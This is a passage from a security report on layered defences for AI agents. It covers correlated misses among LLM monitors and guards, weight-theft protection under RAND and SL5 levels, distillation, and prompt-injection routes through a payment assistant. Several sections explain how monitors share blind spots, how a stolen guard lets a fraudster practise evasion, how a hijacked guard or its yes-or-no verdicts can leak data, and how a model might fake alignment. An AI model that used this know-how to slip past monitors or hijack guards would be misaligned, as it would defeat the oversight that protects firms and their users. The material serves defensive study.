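*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It paired programs written by language models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were in common use. A pair failed only if both programs failed. On one task, a puzzle about number sequences, the study compared pools of programs that failed on average once in 10,000 tests. Compared with a single program, pairs of human programs failed 168 times less often, pairs of language-model programs about 3,300 times less often, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times less often. If the two programs in a pair had failed independently, the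 pair would have failed 10,000 times less often. In some other pools for the same task, mixed pairs failed even less often than independence would predict.

As Littlewood and Miller's model suggests, the reason is that different test cases were hard for people and for the models. Nearly three quarters of the test cases in that task defeated about 43% of the human programs but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. On another of the three tasks, the commercial models' programs failed often on almost every test, perhaps because of how they formatted their answers, so the benefit depends heavily on the task. Almeida and colleagues also warn that estimates for very reliable programs can be inflated, because a single remaining type of fault may dominate them.

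All of these experiments tested code written by people or models, not guards. A finished program always responds the same way to the same input, and the random test cases weren't designed to defeat it. A guard reads ordinary language, some of it written by people who want it to fail. The experiments are a reason not to assume that guards fail independently, but they don't show how often two guards will miss the same attacks.

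### Models that give the same wrong answer

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

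Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When two models from Google and a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The firm that rents three voting models could run a similar comparison to see how often its models make the same mistakes.

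The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it doesn't translate directly into a rate of joint misses. A model voting on a fraudulent invoice can be wrong only by approving it, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The firm needs to know how often both are wrong about the same invoice.

It is also unclear whether stronger models share more failures with other models. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. The two teams used different tasks and measures, so both findings could be correct. A firm that replaces its voting models with newer ones can't assume that the new models' failures will overlap more, or less, than the old ones' did.

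Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues had models grade the answers of other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. In the payment example, a monitor that misreads an invoice in the same way as the assistant will not flag the payment.

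*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses a measure of similarity that allows for differences in accuracy, and finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Yang's summary, it concludes that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another.

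A related concern is that developers use similar methods to make most models behave. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers seven techniques for getting a model to act as its developers intend, and seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques require few enough extra resources to fit easily into current practice: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another model's ratings, or on answers from a weaker model. According to the paper, these three fail under almost all the same conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in its development to pretend to share its developers' aims.

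Six of the seven techniques can fail if a model learns the wrong lesson from its training and behaves well only in situations like those it trained on. The exception is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not act, which would probably be less capable than today's models.

The paper concludes that, because of this overlap, a less reliable technique can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. One pair it describes as promising is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and direct adjustment of a model's internal representations. Debate could expose a model that was pretending, and the adjustment would still work under several of the conditions in which debate fails.

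The paper's analysis is based on how each technique works rather than on measurements, and the paper calls it highly exploratory. The analysis matters most for the last of the three attackers, the guarded model itself. If that model and its monitor had the same kind of training, whatever turned the model against the firm may have affected the monitor too.

### Rules and monitors that check an agent's actions

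Yang measured overlap between five components that do the job of the firm's monitor. The test used 1,119 actions that a software agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, and 560 of them were labeled as actions a monitor should block. Four of the components were language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The fifth was a set of 174 rules, which use no language model and each look for a particular pattern in the text of an action.

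Two of the monitors are the models that, as the previous section mentioned, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions and both missed the same 5.2%. To express how much the second monitor was worth, Yang asks how many independent layers, each missing 10.5%, would together miss 5.2%. Every independent layer multiplies the share that gets through by 0.105, so the number of layers n has to satisfy

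0.105ⁿ = 0.052

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, which is 2.96 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.3. The firm's two monitors would therefore give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. The second monitor caught about half of the attacks the first had missed, while an independent one would have caught nearly 90%.

Pairing a monitor with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either of those two monitors. Combined with one of the monitors that missed 10.5%, they missed 1.3%, or 7 actions out of 560. If their misses were independent, the expected rate would be 1.4%, so the pair performed about as well as two independent layers.

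The pattern held for the other combinations. The components sometimes asked for a human to review an action instead of blocking or allowing it, so Yang reports the results in two ways. If such a request counts as a miss, any two monitors were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus any one monitor between 1.9 and 2.1. If it counts as a catch, the ranges are 1.2 to 1.6 and 1.8 to 2.1. Counting requests as catches suits a firm only if someone is available to review its payments.

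Adding more monitors gave diminishing returns. All four together counted as only 1.65 layers by the stricter count, and they all missed the same 19 dangerous actions. Adding the rules cut the number of missed actions to 2. Yang also tried a monitor from a different company, China's DeepSeek, but this didn't help much. It overlapped with the others about as much as Anthropic's models overlapped with one another.

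A component's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it would add to a system. Yang extended the rules to cover more actions involving cloud services, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% by the stricter count. This made no difference to any system that already had three monitors, because the monitors had caught every extra action that mattered. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught a few that the three monitors had missed.

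Differences in how hard the dangerous actions are to catch could, in principle, explain all of the overlap in what the monitors miss. Suppose 21% of the actions are hard, and each monitor independently misses a random half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10.5% of all the dangerous actions, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or about 5.2% of the total. These match the observed figures, even though the monitors in this example share no flaws. Yang tried to estimate how much of the real overlap difficulty explains, but the answer ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how one scores difficulty and counts misses. Some of the rest may come from flaws that the models share, but the data can't show this.

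The result for the rules is less certain than the result for the monitors. Yang detected no overlap beyond chance between the rules and the monitors, but had too little data to rule it out. The rules' developers had also used the largest collection of test actions to improve them, adding a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. On a smaller collection that the rules were not designed for, they missed 53% of the dangerous actions, which would limit their usefulness even if their misses were independent of the monitors'. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every component missed most cases, the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap with the monitors and independence.

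More importantly for security, the actions came from fixed collections, so no attacker was adapting to the rules or the monitors. Adaptation can raise the miss rate. The two guards in the earlier table that share a weakness together miss 2% of frauds when both kinds are equally common. If a fraudster discovers the weakness and sends only invoices for unordered goods, the pair will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Guards with opposite weaknesses miss 0.2% whichever kind the fraudster chooses. Finding guards that differ is therefore more valuable against an adaptive attacker, and relying on an average over past attacks is riskier.

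### Safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapt. They protected Vicuna, a small open model, with seven safeguards and attacked the system with 100 harmful requests from a public test set. The safeguards included a guard model, two classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, and several simpler filters. They repeated the experiment with a version of Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests more readily. Both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

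They argue that earlier discussions had confused three quantities. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker targets each one separately. The second is whether the two safeguards fail on the same input, which is what the covariance formula describes. The third, which the firm most needs to know, is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system. None of these can be calculated from the others. For example, two safeguards might both be easy to defeat but only with different inputs, so each would catch the inputs that defeated the other.

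For the separately targeted attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between each pair of safeguards. A correlation of 1 means exactly the same requests got through both, and 0 means no relation. The correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

They then ran a control in which they attacked the model repeatedly with no safeguard. The results of these runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards therefore existed without them, because some requests were easier to get an answer to than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2.

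The control shows that a high correlation between two safeguards is weak evidence of a common flaw unless one knows how high the correlation would have been without the safeguards. It doesn't show that the safeguards were independent. Yang's measurements include a rough allowance for difficulty but have no such control.

When they gave seven safeguards the same inputs, two had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 attacking prompts. A firm that saw only the correlation might conclude that the two shared a blind spot, when neither was doing anything. Four of the seven left the model's response unchanged for at least 96% of the attacking prompts.

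When testing the safeguards together, Alotaibi and Ahmed focused on six of them and left out the guard model, which was so effective against their main attack that it hid what the others contributed. Based on the separate tests, 47.3% of attacks should have got past all six, but 57.3% did. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. On Llama 2, the six let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and the best single safeguard did about as well alone.

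None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member. False alarms also exceeded the prediction, with 83 refusals of harmless prompts instead of 60. On a second set of harmless prompts, all seven safeguards together refused 398 out of 400 (99.5%), while the model without safeguards refused 16%.

The guard model worked well against one attack and barely helped against another, so a single test is a poor basis for choosing components. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards and 19% of the time with the guard. Measurements of how well two safeguards complement each other have the same limitation, because they only cover the attackers tested.

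To find out whether two safeguards fail together, researchers need them to fail reasonably often. This method is therefore least informative about strong safeguards, which are the ones a firm would want to buy.

### What a second guard still adds

None of this makes a second guard pointless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding one reduces the share of attacks that get through by

first guard's miss rate × share of those misses that the second guard catches

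A second monitor helps whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. Correlation reduces the gain but seldom removes it. If the firm received 1,000 fraudulent invoices in a year and its monitors behaved like Yang's, one monitor would miss 105 of them and two would miss 52. Two monitors with independent errors would miss only 11, but the second monitor would still stop another 53 frauds.

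The gain sometimes disappears. Yang's extra cloud rules added nothing to three monitors, and the second safeguard in each of Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs had no measurable effect. Voting also adds a risk, because two models that share a mistake can outvote one that has the right answer. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, groups of three were much better than single programs on average, but a group in which two programs had the same fault could be worse than the third program alone.

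Overlap in what two monitors miss reduces the second monitor's benefit against fraud, but not the exposure to leaks that it adds. Shared hidden flaws had a different effect, because when products were either all flawed or all sound, correlation reduced the benefit of diversity and the added exposure in the same proportion. Two monitors that misjudge the same invoices may still sit on separate servers, and a thief who wants the firm's mail can try to break into either one. With Yang's figures, the second monitor catches an extra 5.3% of frauds instead of 9.4%, so the ratio of the loss from a fraud to the loss from a leak would have to be about 1.8 times as high to justify the same added exposure.

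The two best guards on the market are not necessarily the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of a break-in. They recommend testing each detector separately on each type of attack, because an average score hides which types each one misses. A buyer with those figures can choose detectors that are strong against different attacks.

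The same figures can also give a guarantee that holds even if the guards' errors aren't independent. Two guards can't both miss more frauds of a given kind than the better of them misses alone. In the earlier example, the guards with opposite weaknesses each miss only 1% of the kind they are good at catching. Even if their errors overlap as much as possible, together they miss at most 1% of frauds, whichever kind the fraudster prefers, compared with 10.5% for either guard alone. For the guards with the same weakness, the guarantee is only 10.5%, no better than for one guard. The guarantee requires both guards to read the same unaltered invoice, and it covers only the kinds of fraud that the firm thought to test.

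## Does every added model mean more weights worth stealing?

A thief may want the models themselves, not just the firm's mail. A thief can run a stolen model without guards or usage limits, and the developer has no record of the requests. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to examine how to prevent such thefts.

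RAND focuses on frontier models, which are at least as capable as the best models of their time. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it.

### RAND's advice

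RAND lists 38 attack vectors for getting at the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Good protection against one does little to stop the others, because many are separate routes to the same weights.

One of the 38 is extra copies that are less well protected, such as backups, a researcher's temporary copy or files left over from training. The security team may not know about them. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. In one, a thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

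RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND judged that no developer could yet reach it.

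From level 2 upwards, developers should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. At level 3, even authorised staff should work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work freely on a network with no outside connections, and only 20 may make copies. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

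Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are large. RAND gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Stealing a tenth of the model would still take about 28 years.

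The same limit protects a small model much less. A guard model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up four gigabytes, so a thief could copy it out in about 14 months. RAND warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The experts also disagreed about its value for large models. Some called it extremely useful, while others called it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

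### Fewer copies and more layers

RAND advises both keeping few copies and adding layers of defence, which may seem to conflict. It asks for two independent security layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. It also recommends a separate component, possibly an AI model, to block malicious inputs at level 3, and another to check outputs at level 4.

The two kinds of advice are compatible if the layers stand between the thief and the weights. Suppose each layer fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a thief has to get through k layers to reach any one of n copies. The probability of losing the weights is then

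1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

| Copies, each behind its own layers | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 1% |
| Three copies | 27.1% | 3.0% |

If each layer of security has a probability p = 0.1 of being breached, three copies behind two layers are safer than one copy behind one layer. A thief needs to steal only one of the copies, but must get through every layer protecting it. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. RAND therefore asks for layers that would each hold even if all the others failed, and wants testers to attack each layer separately.

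*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the links between buildings. It requires every link to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so a spy must defeat both. If one product in ten has a fatal flaw, the chance that both do is 1%. In the motor controller, where the two products protected separate channels, the spy's chance was 19%. Diversity therefore helps to keep a secret when the different products protect the same copy, but not when they protect separate copies.

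The second device increases downtime. If each device is out of service 1% of the time, the link is down about 2% of the time. The draft also includes a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that diversity can add complexity, which may lead to mistakes.

Adding a safety layer conflicts with keeping weights secure if the layer is itself worth stealing or needs access to the weights it protects. A model that screens requests can also be used in a theft. RAND notes that if a system's security depends on a model's judgement, an attacker might manipulate that model as one step towards stealing weights.

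### Which models need an enclave

The SL5 Standard attempts to turn RAND's level 5 into specific requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists, published this first draft in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

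The design centres on "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that itself has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. It runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and its hardware limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that this limit relies on the model being much larger than its outputs, and that developers need other controls when it isn't.

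Enclaves are for "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a similar term differently. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, its "covered frontier models" are those that meet benchmarks in a voluntary government review.

A small guard would normally not be a covered model, and the draft says that lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. But a monitor almost as capable as the model it watches might well exceed the thresholds. Each developer decides which of its models are covered, so two companies could classify similar monitors differently.

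Where a guard or monitor runs also depends on what it reads. The draft treats the inputs and outputs of covered models as critical assets too, since an attacker could use inputs to corrupt a model and outputs to imitate it. A guard that reads them would presumably have to run inside the larger isolated network, even if anyone can download its weights.

A monitor that reads the main model's written reasoning is harder to place. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, to save outgoing bandwidth. The monitor would then have to run inside the enclave, where the developer wants as little software as possible, or the enclave would have to release more data. They don't resolve this in their draft. They recognise that a misaligned model could act like a disloyal employee, but leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

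Filters for incoming data don't raise this difficulty, because the draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated checks have cleared it. Any guard that runs these checks therefore processes hostile text far from the weights. This separation also limits the damage when the filter fails, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

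### What developers do now

SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current practice falls short of level 5 and predicts that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before they reach it. The RAND report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, partly because AI will make less well-funded attackers more capable.

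In May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a model inside protected hardware, with restricted access for the machines' operators. Such hardware can also prove which program it is running. A later section covers this approach, which is a form of confidential computing.

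Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep the weights in few places. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reports that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and used chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. These chips differ in their security features, and the post argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

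### Four kinds of added model

When someone adds a model for safety, the effect on theft depends on which model it is and where it runs.

| Added model | What a thief gains by stealing it | Who protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same frontier model | The same model that any other copy would give | Its developer |
| A second developer's model, reached over an interface | A different frontier model, but only by breaking into that developer | The second developer |
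| A small guard | A weak model and a way to study what the guard misses | Whoever runs the guard |
| A monitor close to frontier strength | A second valuable model | The developer that runs it |

The payment firm could ask one rented model for three verdicts on each invoice. This may not create a new copy of the weights, because the provider already runs many copies and can use them to handle the extra requests. If the provider does add a copy, a thief who steals it gets the same weights as from any other copy.

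Using a second developer's model puts no new weights at risk, because that developer holds them whether or not the firm is a customer. Someone who breaks into the firm finds only its mail and the credentials for the service, which the firm has to protect. The firm also now sends its mail to two companies instead of one.

If a developer follows the SL5 Standard, its most capable model sits on a network with no outside connections, so a rival's model can't monitor it over the internet. The rival would have to hand over its weights and trust the developer's staff and buildings. That would be hard to reconcile with RAND's level 3, which bars third-party services from access to the weights. A rival's model might make fewer of the same mistakes as the model it monitors, but its weights would be exposed at a new site.

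A small guard model is of little use for general tasks, and a thief who wants a general model can often download a better one. The main danger of theft is that the stolen guard helps someone evade the system it came from.

**A monitor close to frontier strength** is the addition that most clearly creates more weights worth stealing. If the monitor and the main model are at different sites, a thief who wants any strong model can try both, and the series-system formula applies. If they share an enclave, a single break-in may yield both, but the second model adds much less to the thief's gain than the first.

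A developer can avoid this exposure by using a weaker monitor, which may also be easier to trust. It can also use an older model whose weights it already has, but those weights must then stay on working machines when they could otherwise be in offline storage. Having the main model check itself adds no new weights, but the monitor then shares all the model's blind spots.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build it. From 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A monitor built with a developer's newest methods could therefore be worth stealing even if it were less capable than the main model.

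Keeping the weights in one place doesn't stop the methods from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods also exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. Adding a monitor works against this if its builders need to know how the main model works.

### One more copy or one more site

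The number of copies is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose a developer runs ten copies of a frontier model in one enclave and wants to add another as a replica. It will have eleven copies whether it puts the new one in the same enclave, under the same staff and behind the same interfaces, or opens a second site.

The table gives invented figures for the yearly chance that a thief obtains the weights by each route. An administrator here is anyone whose access could let a thief reach the weights.

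| Route to the weights | Chance of theft per year | Added with one more copy in the enclave | Added with a first copy at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1% | None | 1 |
| Administrators | 0.1% each | None | 20 |
| Interfaces | 0.5% each | None | 3 |
| Copies | 0.05% each | 1 | 1 |

The original enclave also has one building, 20 administrators and three interfaces. If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to a theft is

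0.99 × 0.999²⁰ × 0.995³ × 0.9995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951

The developer therefore starts with about a 4.89% chance of losing the weights each year. Adding an eleventh copy in the enclave raises this to 4.93%. Putting that copy at a new site instead raises it to 9.13%, which adds almost 90 times as much risk as putting it in the enclave.

If all copies are equally well protected, a new site adds at least as much risk as an extra copy in the enclave, because the new site also holds a copy. The invented figures affect only how much more risk it adds. Even if each copy were ten times riskier than assumed, the new site would still add about ten times as much risk as the extra copy.

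On the same figures, the new site would add 2.4 percentage points of risk instead of 4.2 if the original 20 administrators could run both sites. The SL5 Standard makes this difficult, because it forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas. A monitor placed in the existing enclave could add more risk than an extra copy if it needed its own interface to the weights, because one new interface adds about ten times as much risk as one new copy.

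Assuming that thefts at the two sites are independent probably overstates the risk the second site adds. If both run the same software, a single hidden flaw may expose both, and a thief who can exploit it gains little from a second target. A thief with a limited budget also has to choose between them. But the new site may be less secure, with inexperienced staff and unfinished procedures, and a thief who has to choose will then prefer it.

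None of these figures applies to the payment firm if it only rents models, because it holds no weights. But if it asks a provider for a private copy on its own premises, the provider has to treat the firm's office as a new site.

### What a stolen guard gives away

A stolen guard is mainly useful for practice. Suppose 2% of a fraudster's false invoices would get past the firm's guard, and the firm becomes suspicious after five attempts. The fraudster has about a 10% chance of getting one through by then. With a stolen copy of the guard, the fraudster can test invoices without the firm noticing, find one that passes after about 50 attempts on average, and send only that one. The theft breaches the guard's confidentiality and leads to a breach of integrity at the firm, which accepts a false invoice.

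The assistant and the monitor still have to approve the invoice. They add less protection the more their mistakes overlap with the guard's. In Yang's test, a dangerous action that got past one of two similar monitors had about an even chance of getting past the other. If the firm's guard and monitor overlapped as much on text tailored to the guard, practice against the guard would also help the fraudster get past the monitor.

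A guard may also reveal what its developer considers dangerous. If the firm trained its own guard on past invoices, the weights might even retain details of suppliers or earlier frauds. A guard trained on general examples would reveal less.

Security engineers have long argued against relying on this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key should need to stay secret, and users should be able to change it easily. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial lists the same idea, called "open design", among its eight principles.

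Some developers publish the weights of their guard models. Meta has done so with Llama Guard since 2023, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Anyone can study these models for weaknesses, whether to exploit them or fix them. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. A firm that uses an open guard therefore doesn't need to protect the guard's weights, though it should still protect its settings and the mail the guard reads.

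Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fully apply to guards. A good cipher stays secure while experts study its design for years, because an attacker without the key still can't read the messages. A guard has no separate key, so anyone with its weights can look for its mistakes. As long as guards make mistakes that attackers can find, keeping the weights secret gives some protection by making the search slower and easier to notice. Secrecy can't be the main protection, because attackers can also approximate a guard's decisions from its answers.

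RAND suggests that developers place a secret text, which works a little like a key, before each user's request and change it periodically and whenever someone discovers it. A firm could likewise change a guard's instructions or retrain it after a theft, but only if it knew about the theft. RAND considers protections of this kind less reliable than most of its other measures.

A firm can prepare for theft by testing the guard against people who have a copy of it. If the guard still stops enough fraud to be worth its cost, losing the weights would do limited harm. If nearly all its value disappears, the firm should treat that value as temporary and back up the guard with another check that has different weaknesses.

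### Losing capabilities without losing weights

A competitor can take part of a model's capability without copying its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the US intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". MeriTalk reports that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024.

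The NSA, FBI and CISA advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate research technique but objects to using it to extract restricted capabilities from competitors' models, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists reasoning, coding and acting as an agent among the capabilities a competitor could gain this way without paying the full cost of developing them.

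Distillation usually captures less of a model's capability than stealing its weights would. In April 2026, a White House memorandum said that distilled models did not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The distilled models could still be similar and cheaper, and their makers could leave out the original's safeguards.

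Weight enclaves offer little protection against distillation, because the capability leaves through answers the developer intends to release. Reducing the number of copies doesn't help either, since an attacker needs only one copy behind a public interface. An added monitor can help. At level 3, RAND recommends automated and human checks for requests that look like distillation attempts, both across all of a user's sessions and across many users at once. A small model could do part of this work, and its own weights would be worth far less than the capabilities it helped to protect.

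## Can hostile text pass through one model to reach another?

An attacker who can't copy a guard's weights can still send it text. A guard has to process an email to judge whether it contains planted instructions, so instructions meant for the assistant reach the guard too. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts to obey. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss of the security company Aim Security calls this the basic design flaw of AI agents and compares such an agent to a person who does everything he reads.

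Filters make attacks harder, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that filters can't be guaranteed to stop every attack. When a filter fails, the harm depends on where the text can go next and what the models it reaches are allowed to do.

### Five paths through the payment assistant

Planted text has five main ways to move around the guarded version of the payment assistant.

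| Path | What it can carry | How the firm could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail to assistant | The sender's own words | Have a model without the payment key read the mail |
| Mail to monitor | The same words, if the monitor sees the invoice | Show the monitor only the proposed payment |
| Assistant's output to monitor | Passages that the assistant quotes or paraphrases | Allow only fixed fields, such as payee and amount |
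| Monitor's comments to assistant | Text or records that the monitor has read | Allow only a code from a short list of reasons |
| Shared memory and logs | Anything a component has written down | Record where each entry came from |

Closing a path usually means losing useful information. A monitor that never receives the invoice can't detect that the assistant proposes to pay a different amount from the one billed. Google accepted this kind of loss in Chrome, where the monitor receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. The monitor has less context than the planning model, but a web page can't pass hostile text to it directly.

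Chrome's monitor also explains its vetoes so that the planning model can try again. Such comments are useful, but they let text pass from the monitor back to the model it checks. In the payment example, a monitor that has read hostile text might repeat it to the assistant, which could give the text more weight because it comes from a safety component. If the monitor can read supplier records that the assistant can't, its comments could also reveal what those records contain.

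Even a yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, so 27 verdicts can convey an eight-digit account number. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a security design discussed below. They regard one leaked bit as unremarkable, but the program could retry after each refusal and leak another. The firm can limit such a leak by capping how many times the assistant may resubmit a payment.

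Hostile text saved in shared memory can affect the assistant after the message that carried it has been processed. A note the assistant makes from a hostile email on Monday could influence a payment on Friday, even if the guard correctly clears everything that arrives on Friday. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore treats stored memory as a separate route for prompt injection.

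### Fooled or hijacked

An attacker can fool a guard into giving the wrong verdict, or hijack it so that it follows the planted text as an instruction and uses its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. If the guard can only pass or withhold the message in front of it, hijacking it gains the attacker no more than fooling it, because even complete control only lets the attacker choose the verdict.

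A hostile email can do more harm if the guard has extra privileges. Some guards remove suspicious passages and pass on a cleaned version. If such a guard processes several messages together, a hostile email could make it change the account number on a genuine supplier's invoice, which the fraudster couldn't otherwise have altered. A guard that can look up senders on the internet could leak the firm's mail through those lookups, and if it can also read the supplier records, it could leak those too.

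Suppose planted text defeats the unguarded assistant in 10% of attempts, and a guard that can only block misses a tenth of those. The fraudster then succeeds 1% of the time, or somewhat more if the two models make the same mistakes. Now suppose the firm also gives the guard the payment key, and 3% of attempts hijack the guard. The fraudster's success rate rises to about 4%, still below the 10% rate without a guard. Adding the guard would leave the firm worse off only if more than about 9% of attempts hijacked it.

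That threshold depends on how much damage a hijacked guard can do. If it could do ten times the damage of a single false payment, perhaps because its key had no spending limit, the guard would do more harm than good once 0.9% of attempts hijacked it. Removing a privilege the guard doesn't need may therefore protect the firm more than making it slightly harder to deceive.

### When a guard that can only block does harm

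If a guard can only block messages, an attacker who fools it gets through a message that the assistant would have received anyway. The firm is about as safe as it would have been without the guard, provided nothing else changed when it installed one.

Adding a guard model often makes people less careful about other checks. Suppose an office used to phone suppliers about every new account number, and the calls caught 90% of frauds. The firm installs a guard that misses 10% of frauds, and the staff feel safe enough to make only half the calls. The success rate of ordinary fraud falls from 10% to 5.5%, but a fraudster who knows how to get past the guard now succeeds 55% of the time, up from 10%. Sagan described the same effect among guards at nuclear sites. Making every call carries a risk too, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

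A guard can also block too much. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that most either made the system much less useful or left it insecure. A payment firm whose guard withheld many genuine invoices could lose more through late payments than it saved by preventing fraud.

An attacker can exploit false alarms more if the guard keeps information from one message to the next. If it checks each message separately, hostile text can only get its own message withheld, which does the firm no harm. But if the guard keeps a record of suspicious senders, or pauses all payments after several alarms, one attacker may be able to stop the firm from paying everyone else.

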